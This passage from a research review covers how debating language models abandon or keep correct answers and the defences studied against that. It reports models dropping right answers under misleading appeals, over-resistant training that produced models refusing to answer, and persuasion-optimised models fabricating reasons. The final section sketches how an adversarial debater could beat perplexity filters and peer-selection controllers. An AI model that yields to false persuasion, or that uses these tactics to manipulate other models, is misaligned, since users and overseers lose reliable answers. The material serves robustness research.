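Balanced training reduced harmful flips without reducing beneficial ones, even in a model much larger than the two that produced the conversations. Training only to resist made both models far less willing to accept corrections, and it did not make the 70B model more resistant on average. Its results also varied greatly between training runs, some of which produced a model that refused to answer questions.

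The balanced model also seemed to decide whether to switch based on how plausible it found each answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions to switch using the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. How confident the messages sounded had no significant effect. This should protect a model from an opponent that merely sounds certain, but not from a false answer that the model already finds plausible.

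In a further test, the 70B model discussed questions with an untrained 8B model, with no judge. The model that answered first was also the first to reconsider. Before the large model received balanced training, the pair averaged about 75% accuracy when the small model answered first and 69% when the large one did, because the small model often persuaded the large one to abandon right answers. After the training, the averages were 75% and 73%.

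*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* extended this approach with Holistic DPO. The researchers recorded Llama-3.1-8B's replies to misleading and corrective appeals, then had GPT-4o mini write replacements that refuted the misleading appeals and accepted the corrections. Training favoured the replacements over Llama's own replies, and right answers over wrong ones afterwards. A comparison version used only the refutations. The table shows results on new questions after three appeals.

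| Questions and training | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after misleading appeals | Accuracy after corrective appeals | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, original | 72.0% | 4.2% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 71.7% |
| Safety, resist only | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.2% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Safety, Holistic DPO | 89.0% | 76.5% | 96.7% | 14.0% | 70.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, original | 37.4% | 1.3% | 99.2% | 96.7% | 98.7% |
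| MMLU-Pro, resist only | 36.5% | 34.1% | 45.6% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, Holistic DPO | 37.5% | 9.9% | 93.4% | 73.5% | 89.4% |

On the safety questions, Holistic DPO removed most of the harmful flips and almost none of the beneficial ones. The rise in accuracy from 4.2% to 76.5% somewhat overstates the gain in resistance, because it also reflects better first answers. If the model's initial accuracy had stayed at 72.0%, its final accuracy would have been about 62%. The resist-only model had the highest accuracy after misleading appeals, but it accepted hardly any corrections, so its selectivity was close to zero.

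Holistic DPO worked much less well on MMLU-Pro. It reduced both kinds of flip, but the model still lost almost three quarters of its right answers. One possible reason is that a model can often recognise the safe option in a safety question from its wording, whereas an MMLU-Pro question may require knowledge that the model lacks. The training raised first-answer accuracy by 17 points on the safety questions but hardly at all on MMLU-Pro, which fits this explanation.

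These two studies trained models from 2023 and 2024, none of which were reasoning models. Current models might need less training of this kind, but newer versions are not always firmer. Llama-3.1-8B lost 94.2% of its correct answers on the safety questions, compared with 80.6% for the older Llama-3-8B. Newer versions of Mistral and Qwen also did worse than their predecessors.

### Learning from its own disagreements

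Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, trained models to reason about mathematics problems on which their own attempts disagreed. A model first wrote eight solutions to a problem. In the more successful version of the method, the researchers then gave it a new prompt containing one solution with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order. Each answer appeared only once, so the model had no majority to follow when it wrote another solution. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in both the first attempts and the later ones.

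The researchers tested groups of five copies of a model on four sets of mathematics problems and compared the majority vote before and after one round of debate.

| Model | Ordinary training: before and after debate | Self-debate training: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% → 33.6% | 34.1% → 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.8% → 52.9% | 54.2% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.2% → 53.6% | 56.7% → 61.6% |

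Debate made almost no difference with ordinary training. Self-debate training improved the first answers and made debate more useful, especially for the largest model.

Liu and colleagues explain this with a formula for how an agent's belief changes. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gives to the right answer. In each round, it adds weight for its peers' answers and for its own criticism of what it has read. If its peers are on average as likely to be right as it is, counting their answers leaves *p* unchanged on average. The expected new belief is

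p + δ / (S + C)

Here S is the weight of all earlier evidence, C is the weight added in this round, and δ is how much more weight the agent's criticism gives the right answer than its current belief would. Suppose *p* is 0.5, S is 10 and C is 6, of which 2 comes from the agent's own criticism. Criticism that repeats the agent's belief gives the right answer 1 of those 2, so δ is 0 and *p* stays at 0.5. Better criticism might give it 1.6, which makes δ 0.6 and raises *p* to about 0.54. The same criticism has less effect in later rounds because S keeps growing.

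In this model, an agent becomes more accurate by checking its peers' reasoning rather than counting their answers. The experiments can't show whether the training prevented harmful flips, encouraged beneficial ones or both, because the main results give only the accuracy of answers and votes. The method also needs problems with checkable answers.

### Instructions to be cautious or open-minded

Changing a prompt is much cheaper than training. Bilgin, Sami and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion*, gave models a "belief box", a written list of statements that the model supposedly believes, each with a strength from 1 to 5. The prompt also set the model's open-mindedness from very low to very high. The researchers describe the intended effect as

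v′ = v + λa

where v is the strength of a belief before an argument, v′ is its strength afterwards, a is the force of the argument and λ is the model's open-mindedness. Since λ scales true and false arguments by the same factor, it can make a model move more or less but can't make it more selective.

The results fit the formula. In 46 ethical cases, each with a winning and a losing argument, instructing models to be more open-minded generally made them switch more often, both towards the winning side and away from it.

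Bilgin and colleagues also wrote a right answer in models' belief boxes at full strength and had them defend it against peers who supported a wrong one. Even with very high open-mindedness, GPT-4o mini gave up its answer in only 3.2% of debates with one opponent and 0.6% of those with three. Llama-3.3 and Phi-4 gave up theirs in about 18% and 15%. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, GPT-4o mini gave up 71.3% of its right answers on MMLU-Pro. The two studies used different questions and arguments, but the written belief may have made the model firmer, much as restatement did in policy debates. The group tests included no models that started with a wrong answer, so they can't show whether a belief box also blocks corrections.

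Asking the model directly to use good judgement worked slightly better. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* told Llama-3.1-8B to be cautious, to accept correct information and not to be swayed by information that might be wrong. On safety questions, harmful flips fell from 94.2% to 81.1% and accepted corrections rose from 71.7% to 87.3%. On MMLU-Pro, harmful flips fell by only two points and accepted corrections hardly changed. Hao and colleagues told the most switch-prone agents to change their answers only for a concrete reason, and both harmful and beneficial switches fell.

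### Controlling what a model reads

Protocols can also protect correct answers by limiting when and how models see one another's work. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that untrained models usually copied the first answer they saw, even when they would have answered differently alone. The researchers therefore collected independent first answers before each discussion. A protocol could go further and have each model solve the problem again before it reads its peers' latest replies.

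The evidence for this second step is indirect. In tests by Soffer and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning halved the rate at which models adopted a unanimous wrong answer, although the models had already seen that answer when they began to reason. The models still conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, so working out an answer again may help least where a model is most likely to be wrong. Because the majority was always wrong, the tests don't show whether reasoning also made the models less willing to adopt right answers.

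Another approach is to remove doubtful replies from one round of debate before the next begins. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe two versions of this in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*. In one, the model labels each reply "yes", "no" or "not sure". In the other, software keeps only the reply with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model.

The perplexity filter had mixed effects on accuracy. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH benchmark by 9 points, to 80.2%, but a vote among six independent solutions, without debate, reached 82.0%. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, the filter lowered accuracy on MATH from 79.2% to 75.0%. Low perplexity is also an unreliable sign of correctness, since fluent text can be wrong. Confidence scores based on token probabilities had also failed to keep reasoning models from abandoning right answers.

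In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) control which peers each model reads. After each round, software measures how similar the models' conclusions and reasoning are. One small controller uses these measurements to select each model's peers, and another adjusts how random the model's next reply will be. The researchers train only the controllers, rewarding them when the group answers correctly.

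In one debate, three agents had to use a formula that included 1/(4π)⁶ to work out how many loops a physics diagram contained. One correctly answered three and the others answered six. The controller hid both wrong answers from the first agent, which solved the problem again and kept its answer. One of the others read both peers' responses and found its mistake. Each loop contributes a factor of 1/(4π)², so the exponent 6 means three loops. The last agent corrected itself a round later.

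The researchers measured switches in both directions in groups of three agents based on Qwen3-8B. Here, a switch is harmful when an agent with the right answer adopts the majority's wrong one, and beneficial when an agent with a wrong answer adopts the majority's right one.

| Benchmark | Harmful: ordinary debate | Harmful: perplexity filter | Harmful: selected peers | Beneficial: ordinary debate | Beneficial: perplexity filter | Beneficial: selected peers |
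|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 32.7% | 12.5% | 65.2% | 79.0% | 84.2% |
| MATH-500 | 51.4% | 70.9% | 18.3% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| ARC-C | 22.5% | 62.5% | 14.2% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 94.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 31.0% | 18.3% | 79.3% | 78.9% | 86.7% |

Selecting peers reduced harmful switches and increased beneficial ones on all four benchmarks. The perplexity filter increased harmful switches on two of them, with the largest increase on ARC-C. This may be because the filter keeps a single reply for the whole group, so an agent with the right answer may see only a peer's wrong answer instead of its own correct one.

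Some of these percentages probably rest on few cases. Each benchmark had at most 400 questions, and the groups answered at least 90% correctly on GSM8K and ARC-C, so a wrong majority can't have been common there. The study also lacked a control condition without peers.

Compared with ordinary debate, peer selection also raised newer models' average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, from 49.3% to 62.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 51.1% to 58.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The researchers broke down flips by direction only for Qwen3-8B.

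### When the opponent is rewarded for winning

None of these tests rewarded anyone for finding the finished model's weaknesses. The peers shared the goal of a correct answer or followed a fixed instruction, and GPT-4o mini wrote the appeals in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* in advance. A debater in training can drop arguments that fail and repeat those that work. Suppose 14% of false arguments make a model give up a right answer. If each argument's success were independent, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of ten arguments worked (1 − 0.86¹⁰). The real figure would be lower because some answers are harder to change than others, but an average over ordinary arguments still understates the risk from an opponent that can choose the best one.

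*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* shows how much the persuader can matter. A trained persuader won over GPT-5.6 Luna in 75% of its attempts, while a copy of Luna succeeded in 38.3%. Although Luna was judging proposals rather than defending correct answers, a test that used only copies of Luna as persuaders would have missed about half of the acceptances.

Each fix also has a weakness that an opponent could exploit. Against a model with persuasion-balanced training, a debater could look for false answers that the model already rates as plausible. It could write fluent text to pass a perplexity filter, or imitate other agents' wording to influence a controller that measures similarity. The studies above do not appear to have tested these attacks, so their success rates are unknown.

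Giving reasons is not a sign of honesty either, as the fabrications reported in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* showed. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) criticises training models to resist bare assertions and accept messages that give reasons, because this ignores whether the source is reliable. Such training destroyed the original model's partial ability to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Preference training on examples labelled by reliability taught models to tell them apart, but training models to imitate the same answers did not.

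That remedy depends on knowing which source is reliable. In a judged debate, both speakers may be copies of the same model, and either could invent a good record. A stronger test of any of these fixes would be to train a debater against the finished model, then measure the model's resistance and acceptance again.
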